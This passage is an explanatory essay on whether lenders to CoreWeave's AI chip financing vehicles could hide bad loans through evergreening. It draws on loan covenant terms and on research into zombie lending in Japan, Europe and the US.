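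The second test values chips using a formula, so a fall in the market price of used chips doesn't affect it. Three years after purchase, a $100,000 server counts as $50,000 whether a buyer would pay $70,000 or $20,000 for it. The lenders could therefore have too little collateral even though the borrower passes every test.

The four newer loans use repayment percentages fixed at signing. Repayments began in April 2026 for DDTL 3.0 and were due to begin in November for DDTL 5.0. They start in February 2027 for DDTL 5.5 and by the middle of that year for DDTL 4.0. CoreWeave leaves the percentages out of its public filings, so outsiders don't know how quickly it has to repay the debt.

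### When a customer renegotiates

Suppose a customer has two years left on its contract and will pay $350 million a year, or $700 million in total. The subsidiary owes its lenders $500 million, so the remaining contract payments are exactly 1.40 times the debt. The subsidiary repays $250 million a year, which leaves it $100 million a year. These invented figures ignore interest, running costs and the depreciated-cost test. They also assume that no lump sum is due at the end of the loan; the 1.40 ratio would not count one.

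Then the customer gets the price cut in half. In some versions of the deal, it also agrees to stay for twice as long.

| New contract | Loan terms | Principal due | What the parent must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175 million a year for two years | Contract-cash test | $250 million at once, then $125 million a year | $250 million at once, with $50 million a year coming back |
| $175 million a year for two years | Fixed schedule | $250 million a year | $75 million a year |
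| $175 million a year for four years | Contract-cash test alone | $125 million a year | Nothing |
| $175 million a year for four years | DDTL 2.1's minimum | $250 million a year for two years | $75 million a year for two years |

In the first two rows, the contract will bring in $350 million and the debt is $500 million, so the parent ends up $150 million out of pocket either way. The parent has to pay sooner under the contract-cash test, because $350 million of future payments can support only $250 million of debt. After a price cut, the lender therefore requires a larger next repayment instead of being lenient.

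The parent has to cover any shortfall because the subsidiary has no other business. Under a full guarantee, the lenders can demand the money. The parent can also choose to put new equity into the subsidiary, which the agreement calls an equity cure. If it does neither, the loan defaults and the lenders can take the chips. With DDTL 4.0, the lenders might have to absorb the shortfall themselves, which helps explain why they wanted a customer as strong as Meta.

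In the third row, a bad loan could go unnoticed. The customer pays half as much for twice as long, so total contract cash stays at $700 million and the ratio at 1.40. The subsidiary halves its repayments, nobody misses a payment, and the lenders depend on ageing chips for two more years. This is very close to evergreening, except that the change is made in the customer's contract and the lender need not do anything. The depreciated-cost test would limit this but might not prevent it.

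### The clause that keeps the old schedule

DDTL 2.1 prevents this. Under a clause added in September 2025, "no modifications" to the customer contracts can reduce a repayment below the amount implied by the spreadsheets in force at signing. The same applies if the customer extends or renews. In the fourth row, the subsidiary must still repay $250 million a year, so the parent has to provide $75 million in each of the first two years. The parent may get that money back in years three and four, when the debt has been repaid and the customer is still paying, but it now takes the risk that the customer leaves early.

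This works against evergreening because the shortfall appears at the next repayment, when somebody has to pay it or admit a default. Other terms support the clause. CoreWeave must update the repayment spreadsheet whenever an amendment cuts a contract's value by at least 3 percent. The wider agreement bars material changes that harm the lenders, and treats cuts totalling $200 million as material.

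The lenders can waive these terms. Holders of more than half of DDTL 2.1 can agree in writing to lower repayments, and a lender that wanted to avoid recording a loss might well do so. The clause only stops a borrower and its customer from extending a loan without the lenders' consent. A few private funds could probably reach such an agreement more quietly than a large group of investors, so DDTL 5.0, the first of these loans that banks syndicated publicly, may be harder to renegotiate quietly.

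Fixed schedules give the newer loans similar protection, because repricing a contract doesn't change the percentages. The loans also have cash traps, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, found in all four. If a breach would let a customer cancel, cash stops flowing to the parent and stays with the lenders. This keeps money in the deal but can't replace a customer who has left.

### Where losses could still wait

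The protections are weakest when a contract ends on time and nobody renews it. DDTL 5.5 lasts about five years, but its customer contracts average about three. CoreWeave presents this as a way to finance shorter, more profitable deals, and notes that the contracts behind its earlier loans ran to the end of the debt. If the loan were repaid evenly over five years, two fifths would still be owed when a three-year contract ended. The actual schedule may be faster. Even so, lenders would need a renewal or another customer at a good price, and for a while they could reasonably disagree about whether they would lose money.

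The older agreement also gives a troubled subsidiary time to recover. If the debt exceeds the permitted share of depreciated cost, the subsidiary has 90 days to bring in more contracts before the breach counts as a default. It also has 90 days to replace an important customer contract that it loses. The lenders' representative can extend either deadline. The parent can cure a missed payment or a failed test with new equity, usually within a few weeks, and the cure provision doesn't limit how often it can do this. Most of these terms are ordinary, and a sound business that has lost one customer may need three months to find another. But if lenders kept extending the deadline after they had good reason to think no customer would come, that would be evergreening.

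A customer's duty to pay also depends on CoreWeave delivering. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI can cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control and get back any advance payment for services not yet provided. CoreWeave would have to pay that refund, probably after spending much of the money on equipment. Under the DDTL 3.0 terms reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, projections of contract cash leave out advance payments already received, so lenders at least don't count that money as future cash.

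Most of these problems ultimately fall on the parent, which has also borrowed heavily. CoreWeave's total debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but only about $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries. The other $17.9 billion was at the parent or in vendor financing, where a supplier lets the buyer pay later. In the same period, the parent raised $3.0 billion by selling new shares, about a sixth of that $17.9 billion.

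Under the newest loan, the lenders finance at most 70 percent of the equipment cost, so the parent supplies at least $300 million for $1 billion of chips. The lenders count that money as equity, which protects them by taking the first losses. But if the parent borrowed it, the group as a whole has paid for the chips entirely with debt, which undermines that protection.

An equity cure has the same weakness, because the parent could borrow the cash it uses to buy new shares in the subsidiary. The chip loan would stay current and its lenders would record no loss, but the parent's creditors would be exposed to the failed deal. This isn't necessarily zombie lending, because investors who buy the parent's bonds at a high yield are charging for the risk, which zombie lenders by definition don't do. Outsiders would still take longer to learn that a particular contract had gone wrong.

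Vendor financing deserves more suspicion because a supplier earns a profit on the equipment as well as interest on the loan, so it can lend on terms that a bank would refuse. CoreWeave owed $6.9 billion of vendor financing with recourse to the parent company in September 2026, up from $4.2 billion in June. The rapid increase could mean that suppliers are lending to keep orders coming, or just that CoreWeave was installing a lot of equipment that quarter.

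So far, the older loans have worked as intended. CoreWeave repaid $1.8 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026 and another $0.4 billion in the third quarter, which is faster than equal instalments would have repaid it. CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan terms, and it has disclosed no cash trap, refund or cancelled contract.

### When the supplier supports its customer

Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and also supports it financially. It owns close to 13 percent of the company, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026), and bought $2 billion of new shares in January 2026. It has also promised that, until 2032, it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* puts the initial value of this agreement, signed in September 2025, at $6.3 billion.

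Spread evenly, the promise comes to a little under $1 billion a year, which is small compared with CoreWeave's revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. It would help with a few empty data halls but could not replace a customer the size of Microsoft or Meta. The money also would not automatically reach a given lender, because the accounts behind DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 collect payments under particular contracts.

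The share purchase may matter more because it can support additional borrowing. If lenders finance 70 percent of equipment, $2 billion of equity can support about $6.7 billion of purchases, and Nvidia would receive much of that as revenue. This is called circular financing because a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia's plans extend well beyond CoreWeave. In August 2026, it announced plans to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield.

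Chip leases can shift the risk to a company with more resources. SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, leases chips from vehicles run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and from a lessor managed by Apollo. In the Apollo deal, SpaceX repays a twentieth of the financed cost each quarter, plus interest, so the lessor recovers its money in five years. Cape Fear Advisors cites reports that SpaceX must pay even if the equipment fails, a much firmer promise than CoreWeave's customers have made. The Valor leases appear on SpaceX's balance sheet as $12.9 billion of debt, because SpaceX keeps so much of the chips' value under them that accounting rules don't treat the chips as sold. Hyperion's structure keeps such debt off Meta's balance sheet.

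Circular financing doesn't by itself mean that demand is weak. If Nvidia invests in CoreWeave and Meta rents CoreWeave's chips with money from advertising, Nvidia's investment has sped up construction for a customer outside the circle that wants the computing power and can pay for it. OpenAI is a harder case because it relies partly on money from investors, and it may be able to pay only while they are willing to keep investing.

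Circular financing hides weak demand when the supplier's money replaces a customer's. If customers leave CoreWeave and Nvidia rents the empty capacity, CoreWeave's revenue holds up and Nvidia's past chip sales still look justified. Lenders may read both as evidence that the market is healthy. Vendor credit can also hide weak demand if a supplier reports a sale to a buyer who will never pay. To look for hidden weakness, an outsider could ask how much of CoreWeave's revenue comes from Nvidia and whether Nvidia has any use for the capacity it rents.

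That is unlikely at current prices. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors in August 2026 that rental prices for the newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago. Intrator has an interest in saying so, and Quartz had reported a few months earlier that chip rental rates had fallen by 50 to 70 percent. Both accounts could be right if prices fell sharply and then recovered. But prices that can move that far give little reason to assume that a three-year contract will renew at the same price. Nvidia's support is also limited, because CoreWeave would need it most in a slump in demand for AI computing, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling too.

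## Why would a lender keep a failing borrower alive?

CoreWeave's lenders can waive the clauses that would expose a bad loan. A lender has good reason to do this if the borrower may recover with more time. It can also gain from waiting when the borrower probably won't recover, because other people bear most of the extra loss.

Zombie lenders give failing borrowers subsidized or lenient terms to avoid admitting a loss. They usually do this by evergreening, or "extend and pretend", which means renewing, extending or topping up a bad loan so that it does not default.

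### Zombie lending and ordinary patience

A patient lender waits because more time raises the amount it can expect to recover. An occupied data center sells for much more than an empty one, so the lender might give the owner six months to find a new tenant, and it would do so even if it had already recorded the whole loss. Many zombie lenders wait largely to keep the loss out of their accounts, so they would not wait if they had already recorded it.

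Banks faced this choice during the 2008 financial crisis with Allied Capital and American Capital, two of the lending funds known as business development companies. Both had more debt, relative to the value of their assets, than their loan terms allowed. According to *Stress Testing Private Credit* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2026), the banks waived the breaches and eventually lost nothing. Chernenko and Scharfstein infer that the banks either felt well protected or thought forced sales would be wasteful. If so, the banks were showing ordinary patience. Repayment alone doesn't prove this, because lenders who make a bad gamble on a failing borrower are sometimes repaid too.

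Outsiders can rarely observe what a lender expected when it granted extra time, so economists often look for a subsidy instead. *Zombie Lending* (Acharya, Crosignani and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, counts a US company as a zombie if its earnings are low compared with its interest bill and it pays a lower interest rate than highly rated companies do. Between 2004 and 2020, weak companies held roughly 10 to 20 percent of listed companies' assets, but those that also borrowed at subsidized rates held far less. Only the subsidized companies seemed to hold back hiring and investment at healthy competitors.

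This test fits AI borrowers poorly. Low earnings are normal for a company that is still building. Another common definition counts only companies at least ten years old, which would leave out many neoclouds even if they were failing. A lender can also be lenient without cutting the interest rate. With payment in kind (PIK), the borrower adds unpaid interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. A loan that charges 12 percent and collects none of it in cash would not look subsidized. PIK has become steadily more common since 2022 in loans by business development companies, according to the Boston Fed's *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?*

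### When waiting pays the lender's owners

Suppose a lender has made a single loan of 100 and the borrower cannot pay. If the lender calls in the loan now and sells the collateral, it recovers 60. If it rolls the loan over, it has a 25 percent chance of getting back 100 and a 75 percent chance of getting only 40. Rolling it over returns 55 on average (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40), so calling in the loan is better overall by 5.

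But the lender has borrowed too, and it must pay its own creditors before its owners get anything. If it can't repay them in full, the owners lose only their investment, a protection called limited liability. The table shows the average amount each group receives.

| Lender's debts | Owners, if it calls in the loan | Owners, if it waits | Creditors, if it calls in the loan | Creditors, if it waits |
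|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 12.5 | 50 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.5 | 60 | 52.5 |

If the lender owes its own creditors 90, calling in the loan leaves the lender's owners with nothing, because the creditors take all 60 that it recovers. Waiting gives the owners a one-in-four chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2.5 on average, but it lowers the amount the creditors can expect to get by 7.5. If the lender owes only 40, its creditors get all their money either way, so the owners bear the whole cost of waiting and prefer to call in the loan.

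The owners' best choice changes at a level of debt between these two cases. If the lender owes D, where D is between 40 and 60, its owners get 60 − D by calling in the loan and an average of 0.25 × (100 − D) by waiting. The two are equal when 0.75 × D = 35, or D is about 46.7, and the owners prefer to wait if the debt is larger. A lender that owes 50 could call in the loan, repay everyone and keep 10, but its owners would get 12.5 on average by waiting. So even a solvent lender can have an incentive to gamble.

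Most lenders have many loans, most of them good. Suppose each bad loan has the payoffs above, and all of a lender's bad loans recover or fail together. If the lender waits, its owners have a one-in-four chance of keeping all their equity. They therefore prefer to wait if calling in the bad loans would cost more than three quarters of that equity. A bank with 8 of equity for every 100 of loans reaches this point when 15 percent of its loans are bad, while a lender with 50 of equity reaches it only at about 94 percent.

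Loans for AI data centers would probably go bad together, because they all depend on demand for computing. This would make the gamble of keeping failing borrowers alive more attractive than if the loans failed independently, since gains on some would then offset losses on others.

The example relies on four conditions:

- The lender is thinly capitalized, meaning that it has little equity compared with the losses it faces.
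- The lender has some choice about when to record a loss. If its accounts had to show the loan at 60 as soon as the borrower faltered, everyone could see that a lender owing 90 was insolvent.
- Supervisors or investors tolerate the delay. The creditors of a lender owing 90 would want it to call in the loan, but depositors with government insurance have no reason to insist, and investors who cannot withdraw their money may have no means to.
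- The borrower needs new credit to pay old debts. While it can make its payments out of income, the lender has no decision to make.

### Losses that only the bank can see

The example simplifies a model from *Preventing Zombie Lending* (Bruche and Llobet, 2013). In their version, each bank knows how many of its loans are bad, but the regulator does not. They prove that a bank's owners do best by calling in either all of its bad loans or none. Calling in half would lock in part of the loss, and the bank might still fail if the other half didn't recover. A bank can therefore switch abruptly from strict to lenient as its bad loans increase.

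A government could pay banks to call in bad loans, but this can be expensive. The lender that owes 90 must end up with 92.5 for its owners to give up a gamble worth 2.5 to them. Calling in the loan raises 60, so the government has to add 32.5 to prevent a waste of 5, and 30 of that goes to the lender's creditors. Bruche and Llobet therefore find that it can be best to leave the most insolvent banks alone, unless their creditors accept some of the losses or a bank failure would do wider damage.

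A government that offered one price for every bad loan would also overpay some banks, because it cannot tell how many bad loans each has. Bruche and Llobet suggest offering banks a menu of fees and prices instead. A bank pays a fee to sell its bad loans at a fixed price, and a higher fee gets it a higher price. A bank with many bad loans will pay more for the better price, so its choice reveals roughly how many it has. With the right fees, the bank's owners end up no better off than if they had gambled, so the scheme doesn't reward careless lending.

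This assumes that the regulator wants to find the losses. Bruche and Llobet note that regulators may also prefer to wait, hoping that the economy recovers and nobody learns that they missed the problem.

### How tolerance can become a trap

*Zombie Lending and Policy Traps* (Acharya, Lenzu and Wang, 2023) models what happens when a government helps weak banks keep lending after an economic shock. This help, called forbearance, includes guarantees to a bank's creditors and permission to delay recording losses. A guarantee is worth most to a bank with large debts and risky loans, so the weakest banks end up lending to the least productive companies.

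Those companies compete with healthy ones for workers and customers, which makes the healthy ones less productive too. A government that cares mainly about near-term output then responds to the weaker economy by extending the help again, so a temporary shock can reduce output permanently. The model draws on Japan in the 1990s and southern Europe after 2010.

The economists find that a little forbearance is useful after a moderate shock if the central bank cannot cut interest rates any further. After a very large shock, they find that the government should offer less forbearance and accept a sharp recession.

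Weak banks are unlikely to solve the problem by raising capital. If the lender that owes 90 calls in its loan, the first 30 of any new money goes to its creditors, so no investor would want to provide that money.

Private credit funds don't have government-insured deposits, so this trap applies to them less directly. But the banks that lend to those funds could create a similar problem if they repeatedly excused breaches of their loan terms.

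### Private funds have more equity than banks

According to Chernenko and Scharfstein, a typical business development company is funded about half by equity and half by debt, and other private credit funds are similar. Given the numbers above, almost all of such a fund's loans would have to go bad before its owners gained from gambling. Thin capital therefore explains zombie lending by banks much better than it explains zombie lending by private funds.

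However, a fund may want to avoid recording losses long before its owners are in danger of losing everything. Most US business development companies cannot take on new debt or pay dividends unless their assets are worth at least 150 percent of their debts, and their bank loans often set similar or stricter limits. A fund with assets of 100 and debts of 50 reaches the 150 percent limit after writing down its assets by 25.

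Bank capital rules can create the same incentive. In a 2021 summary of their model, Acharya, Lenzu and Wang explain that a bank that drops a bad borrower must record a loss, pay for a restructuring or liquidation, and find a new borrower. If a strict capital rule also forces the bank to raise new equity, rolling over the loan may be cheaper. They therefore recommend requiring more capital in good times, before the loans go bad.

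One part of a deal can also be thinly capitalized even when the deal has plenty of equity overall. Bruche and Llobet describe securities backed by commercial mortgages, where a firm called a servicer collects the payments and decides when to foreclose. In about a third of the deals that Gan and Mayer examined, the servicer also owned the part that takes the first losses. These servicers managed bad mortgages more carefully when few borrowers were behind on payments, but delayed foreclosures when many were. A loan to an AI data center could have the same problem if the firm that decides whether to extend it has a small stake that takes the first losses.

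### Reasons that apply to strong lenders

A lender with plenty of capital may rescue a borrower to protect money it has already lent. *Evergreening* (Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez, 2023) models a borrower that will default unless new credit is cheap enough to make staying in business worthwhile. Suppose the borrower owes its bank 100, and the bank would recover 60 after a default. If the bank loses 10 on a generous new loan but gets the old one repaid in full, it ends up with 90 instead of 60. Another lender would refuse to make the new loan because it has no old one to protect.

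Borrowers in this model get ordinary terms while they are healthy and better terms as they approach default, so a company can get a lower interest rate because it owes more. The bank stops helping them when a rescue would cost more than it saves.

In the model, this can happen without a weak bank, hidden information or a recession. The rescue raises the amount the bank recovers, so the bank isn't gambling, and this kind of evergreening is close to ordinary patience except for the subsidy. Much of the harm falls on other companies, because unproductive borrowers survive and keep investing, which prevents some better companies from entering the market. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues estimate that this lowers productivity across the economy by about a quarter of a percent.

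They also found evidence of this behavior in loans by large US banks from late 2014 to 2019, when the banks had plenty of capital and the economy was growing. They compared different banks' lending to the same company at the same time, and counted a company as distressed if its estimated risk of default was in the top tenth. Banks that held more of a distressed company's debt increased their lending to it faster than banks that held less, and offered it better rates, whereas they increased lending more slowly when the company wasn't distressed.

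A bank's share of a company's debt had a large effect on its lending. An increase in that share from none to all of the debt raised loan growth over six months by about 46 percentage points more for distressed companies than for others, and lowered the interest rate by almost one percentage point more. The lower rates suggest that banks were offering more credit, since stronger demand from borrowers would have pushed rates up. Only 539 of the 8,647 observations involved distressed companies, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the pattern held in several other versions of the test.

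Private credit fits this model well, because a single fund or a small group often holds a borrower's entire loan. A high interest rate would not rule out a subsidy, because in a fuller version of the model, subsidized borrowers pay more than other companies but less than they would without the lender's help. AI companies that borrow privately at about six percentage points above the benchmark rate could therefore still be getting a subsidy.

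A strong lender may also wait because it expects another lender to take over the loan. In the example, suppose the chance of refinancing with a new lender raises the probability of full repayment from 25 to 50 percent. Waiting is then worth 70 to the original lender, more than the 60 it would get by not waiting, even if it has no debts of its own. The loan itself is still worth only 55, so the new lender loses 15 on average.

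*A Theory of Zombie Lending* (Hu and Varas, 2021) explains why a new lender might refinance a failing borrower. In its model, a bank learns privately whether a borrower's project is good, while outside investors see mainly how long the borrower has survived. At first, the bank calls in any loan it discovers is bad, because refinancing is a long way off. The borrowers that remain are better on average, so their reputation improves. Later, when refinancing is near, the bank rolls over bad loans along with good ones. Eventually the remaining borrowers all refinance with outside investors, who repay the bank and take on the losses.

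The practice has a limit, because if banks never called in bad loans, investors would learn nothing from a borrower's survival. But Hu and Varas warn that easier loan sales and securitization could make the problem worse. Herweg and Kähny's *Do zombies rise when interest rates fall* (2025) presents a related model in which a drop in interest rates makes rolling over bad loans more attractive until banks adjust their contracts.

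The evidence for this theory is weaker. Hu and Varas cite First NBC Bank in New Orleans, which counted as well capitalized until February 2015 even though examiners criticized it for making new loans to cover payments on old ones. But a bank that hides bad loans also overstates its capital, and First NBC failed in 2017. Acharya and colleagues conclude in their survey that the theory conflicts with the banking research, because researchers had not found well-capitalized banks doing zombie lending. Later results from Faria-e-Castro and colleagues weaken that objection, although they support a different motive for the lending.

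A private fund could be in the position Hu and Varas describe if it lent money to build a data center, expected bond investors to refinance the loan later, and knew something important that those investors did not. The fund is less likely to have such an advantage if Meta has guaranteed the payments than if the tenant is a start-up that doesn't publish its accounts.

Individual managers can have their own reasons to delay. Hu and Varas contrast their theory with a 1994 model by the economist Raghuram Rajan, in which loan officers roll over bad loans to protect their careers. A private credit manager who is raising money for a new fund might do the same, even if the existing fund has plenty of equity.

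Finally, a large lender may avoid calling in a loan because selling that borrower's collateral would lower the value of the collateral behind its other loans. *Fire Sales and Zombie Lending* describes banks that keep defaulted borrowers alive when the collateral would sell at a steep discount, especially if the bank has a large share of the market. In the example, the lender gains 5 by calling in the loan. But if it had ten such loans and the sale reduced what it could recover on each of the other nine by 0.6, it would lose 5.4, more than it gained. A lender that waits for the price of a building to recover may simply be patient, but AI chips lose value as they age, so their price would have to recover quickly for the wait to pay off.

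## What happened when lenders hid bad loans before?

The best-known case is Japan. Share prices fell about 60 percent in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their banks, and the collateral for their loans was worth far less. The government largely responded by denying the problem and putting off reform, according to *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008).

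The rules also gave banks a reason to be lenient. A bank usually had to set aside 70 percent of a distressed loan's value against losses, but at most 15 percent if it restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest rate.

Banks made heavy use of this freedom. The Nikkei newspaper found that they had classed nearly three quarters of their loans to companies that went bankrupt in 2000 as sound or only in need of monitoring (reported in Peek and Rosengren 2003, *Unnatural Selection*).

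### Which lenders supported weak companies?

Peek and Rosengren matched companies listed on the Tokyo stock exchange with each of their lenders from 1993 to 1999, and checked whether each lender increased its loans from one year to the next. Weaker companies were more likely to get more credit. Share prices then did about 3 percentage points worse over the following year for those that got more from their main bank, the lender with the closest ties to the company. The banks were therefore not using inside knowledge to pick companies that were about to recover.

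A bank's own capital mattered most when the borrower was weak. The estimates imply that a bank within one percentage point of its minimum capital ratio had higher odds of lending more to a company than a bank with at least two points to spare. (The odds are the chance that the bank lent more divided by the chance that it did not.) The odds were only about 8 percent higher for an average company, but about 50 percent higher for a company that lost 5 percent of its assets in a year and held only a tenth of its assets in liquid form. The final version of the study, Peek and Rosengren (2005), also concludes that banks near the minimum did more evergreening.

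The results also varied with the lender's ties to the borrower. Many Japanese companies belonged to a keiretsu, a group of businesses that own shares in one another and often share a bank. The table shows the estimated change in the odds that a lender lent more to a company when the company's return on assets (profit as a share of assets) was one percentage point lower.

| Lender | Increase in the odds of lending more |
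|---|---|
| The company's main bank | 9–10 percent |
| Other commercial banks | 6–8 percent |
| Insurers and other non-banks in the company's keiretsu | 6–7 percent |
| Government-controlled banks | About 5 percent |
| Insurers and other non-banks outside it | About 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero |

So non-banks evergreened loans too, but apparently only to companies in their own group.

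Low capital may explain less of this than it first appears. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, reran the analysis on the published data. They agree that weakly capitalized banks favored weak companies more strongly, but found that better-capitalized banks favored them too. One possible explanation is that government pressure and business ties mattered as much as capital. Another is that many of the "better-capitalized" banks were weak, since by one estimate Japan's big banks had true capital ratios of about 2 percent when they reported 10 percent. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because the banks that most needed to hide losses also had the least reliable accounts.

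### How does a failing company hurt healthy ones?

Suppose an industry can produce 100 units a year and used to sell them all at a price of 10. Demand then weakens, so the industry can sell only 80 units at that price, or all 100 at 8. The price stays at 10 if failing companies close 20 units of capacity, but falls to 8 if their lenders keep them running.

Suppose a healthy company could add a little modern capacity at a full cost of 9 per unit, including a normal return for its investors. It would build at a price of 10 but not at 8. A start-up with the same costs would also stay out of the market at 8. The failing companies can keep selling at that price, even if they lose money, because their lenders cover the losses.

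Two other effects make this worse. Failing companies hold on to workers, so healthy ones must pay more to hire. Lower profits also reduce the value of healthy companies' collateral, which may make it harder for them to borrow. Caballero and colleagues argue that this is why even Japan's sound banks saw few good lending opportunities.

To test the idea, the researchers needed to identify zombies without using profits, because if zombies were defined as unprofitable companies, an industry full of them would perform badly by definition. They calculated the lowest interest bill an excellent borrower could expect, based on prime rates for bank loans and the lowest recent rates on convertible bonds, and counted any company that paid less as a zombie. By the early 2000s, about 30 percent of listed companies in the sectors they studied were zombies, and these held about 15 percent of the assets.

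This measure misses the simplest form of evergreening, in which a bank makes a new loan at a normal interest rate and the borrower uses it to repay an old one. But that may not have been the usual method in Japan. Of 120 rescues described in the financial press, 44 included debt forgiveness and 36 included interest concessions, but only 19 included new loans.

Caballero and colleagues studied 1,844 to 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. They found that healthy companies invested less and hired more slowly when zombies held more of their industry's assets. They estimated the losses by comparing the outcome with a case in which the zombie share had stayed at its average for 1981 to 1992. A typical healthy wholesaler lost investment worth 43 percent of its capital over the next ten years, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. A stricter estimate, which counts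 only the extra damage to healthy companies compared with zombies, is 17 percent. Employment growth at a typical healthy property company was 9.5 percentage points lower over the decade, or about 3 points lower on the stricter estimate.

These estimates differ enough that the size of the harm is uncertain. Companies in an industry with many zombies might also hire slowly because the industry is doing badly, not because of the zombies. Caballero and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing companies within the same industry and year. The effect on investment held up well, but the effect on employment weakened and was no longer statistically significant once they also controlled for each company's sales growth.

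Later research supports the first and last steps of the argument better than the steps between them. In their survey, Acharya and colleagues describe a study of 11 European countries from 2009 to 2016. It found that healthy companies facing more zombies had lower markups and higher input costs, and that prices rose more slowly. Research on Spain instead found higher markups and lower material costs. Markups rose there because fewer companies entered, which reduced competition.

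In *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation?* (2024), Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues argue that weaker competition also reduced the incentive to innovate. Companies applied for fewer patents, especially in high-technology and research-intensive industries. Both accounts predict that healthy companies will do less, either because prices are too low to justify investment or because too few rivals push them to innovate.

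### Europe after the "whatever it takes" pledge

In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB then announced a program under which it could buy the government bonds of troubled countries. It never bought any bonds under the program, but the announcement raised their prices, which gave a windfall to the banks that held them.

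*Whatever It Takes* (Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, 2019) studies how this windfall affected lending. The windfall raised the equity of banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain by about 8 percent on average, compared with about 1 percent elsewhere. Banks that ended up well capitalized lent more to healthy companies. Banks that remained weak mainly made subsidized loans to struggling companies that already owed them money.

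A loan counted as subsidized only if a struggling company paid less interest than AAA-rated companies did in the stronger European countries. One Italian publisher borrowed millions of euros on such terms after losing money three years in a row, according to IESE's *Don't feed the zombies* (2019). About 8 percent of the lending in the sample met this test after the announcement, up from 3.5 percent before.

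Government pressure doesn't seem to explain these loans, because they were no more common at banks with large state shareholdings or among state-owned borrowers. The borrowers used much of the money to repay other debts and did not hire or invest more.

Zombie companies defaulted about as often as other companies in 2013 and 2014, but by 2016 about 15 percent of them had defaulted, compared with 7.5 percent of the others. Someone who judged the policy by defaults alone would have wrongly thought it was working until about three years after the loans began.

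Healthy competitors were also harmed. In industries where the zombie share rose by 7 percentage points, the average increase, healthy companies cut investment by an amount equal to 12.5 percent of their capital, and their employment growth was 5.5 percentage points lower. The damage was larger in construction, where they lost the equivalent of 2.6 years of investment.

Portugal provides a cleaner test of the effects of weak capital. In 2011 the European Banking Authority, which sets common standards for EU banks, unexpectedly told a group of large banks to raise their capital ratios. The order did not depend on which companies were borrowing from which banks, so economists could compare banks that suddenly fell short of the requirement with banks that did not.

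In *When Losses Turn into Loans*, Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2023) developed a method to detect under-reported losses in the records of individual loans. They found that the affected banks cut their total lending but moved credit toward distressed companies whose loan losses they had under-reported. If one of these companies had defaulted, the bank would have had to reveal the hidden loss when doing so would have hurt it most. The economists calculate that the resulting misuse of workers, capital and other inputs accounted for about 22 percent of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012.

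That is a large share for a single cause, although the figure covers one bad year in one small economy. The cause is also awkward for regulators, because the banks were responding to a rule meant to make them safer.

### Why the Italian evidence points the other way

The same harm should have been easy to find in Italy, which had a deep recession and whose government did not recapitalize the banks. In *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis*, Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2018) used records of nearly all loans between Italian banks and incorporated companies from 2008 to 2013. Their main test of lending covered 210,904 companies that each borrowed from at least two banks. This let them compare lending by weak and strong banks to the same company in the same year, so differences in how much the company wanted to borrow could not explain the result.

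The researchers did find that weak banks misallocated credit. Bank credit fell by almost 8 percent a year on average, and banks with below-median capital cut lending to healthy companies by 1.5 percentage points more than stronger banks did. The weaker banks made no such extra cut for zombie companies, and were almost one percentage point less likely to end a relationship with one.

But this had a negligible effect on the growth of healthy companies. Few of them wanted to invest in a recession, and those that did could use their own cash or raise equity from their owners. It did have some effect on survival. Schivardi and colleagues estimate that bringing weak banks up to the median capital ratio would have raised the failure rate of zombies by 0.4 percentage points and lowered that of healthy companies by 0.2 points, about a tenth of the total. In a 2020 version of the study, they add that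 keeping weak companies alive during the recession limited the disruption to supply chains and local demand.

Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini also argue in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (2020) that the standard test can find harm where none exists. The problem arises when poor performance helps determine which companies count as zombies. Suppose one company in an industry shrinks by 7 percent a year, three grow by 1 percent and six grow by 7 percent, and any shrinking company counts as a zombie. A recession then lowers every company's growth by 2 percentage points.

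| | Before the recession | After the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average growth of zombies | −7 percent | −3 percent |
| Average growth of healthy companies | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Lead of healthy companies | 12 points | 8 points |

In this invented example, every company loses exactly 2 points and none of them hurts another. The zombie share still rises, and the healthy companies' lead over the zombies shrinks by a third, because three mildly successful companies move into the zombie group and raise its average. A researcher might wrongly conclude that zombies were holding healthy companies back.

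### Does the definition of a zombie decide the answer?

Acharya and colleagues found that only subsidized zombies seem to hold back their competitors. They tried three common definitions of weakness, such as earnings too low to cover interest for three years, and with each one they found harm to healthy companies only when they also required the weak companies to be subsidized.

The subsidized companies were also in worse shape than other weak companies. Under one definition, they paid interest equal to 3.3 percent of their debt, compared with 10.9 percent for the other weak companies, yet 12 percent of them went bankrupt or were taken over within four years, compared with 8 percent of the others.

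This result weakens the objection from Schivardi and colleagues. If harm appeared only because poor performers moved between groups, it should have been clearest under the definitions based purely on poor performance, but no harm appeared under those. The objection still has some force because the size of the statistical distortion depends on how performance varies among companies, and companies in the subsidized group are still selected partly for being weak.

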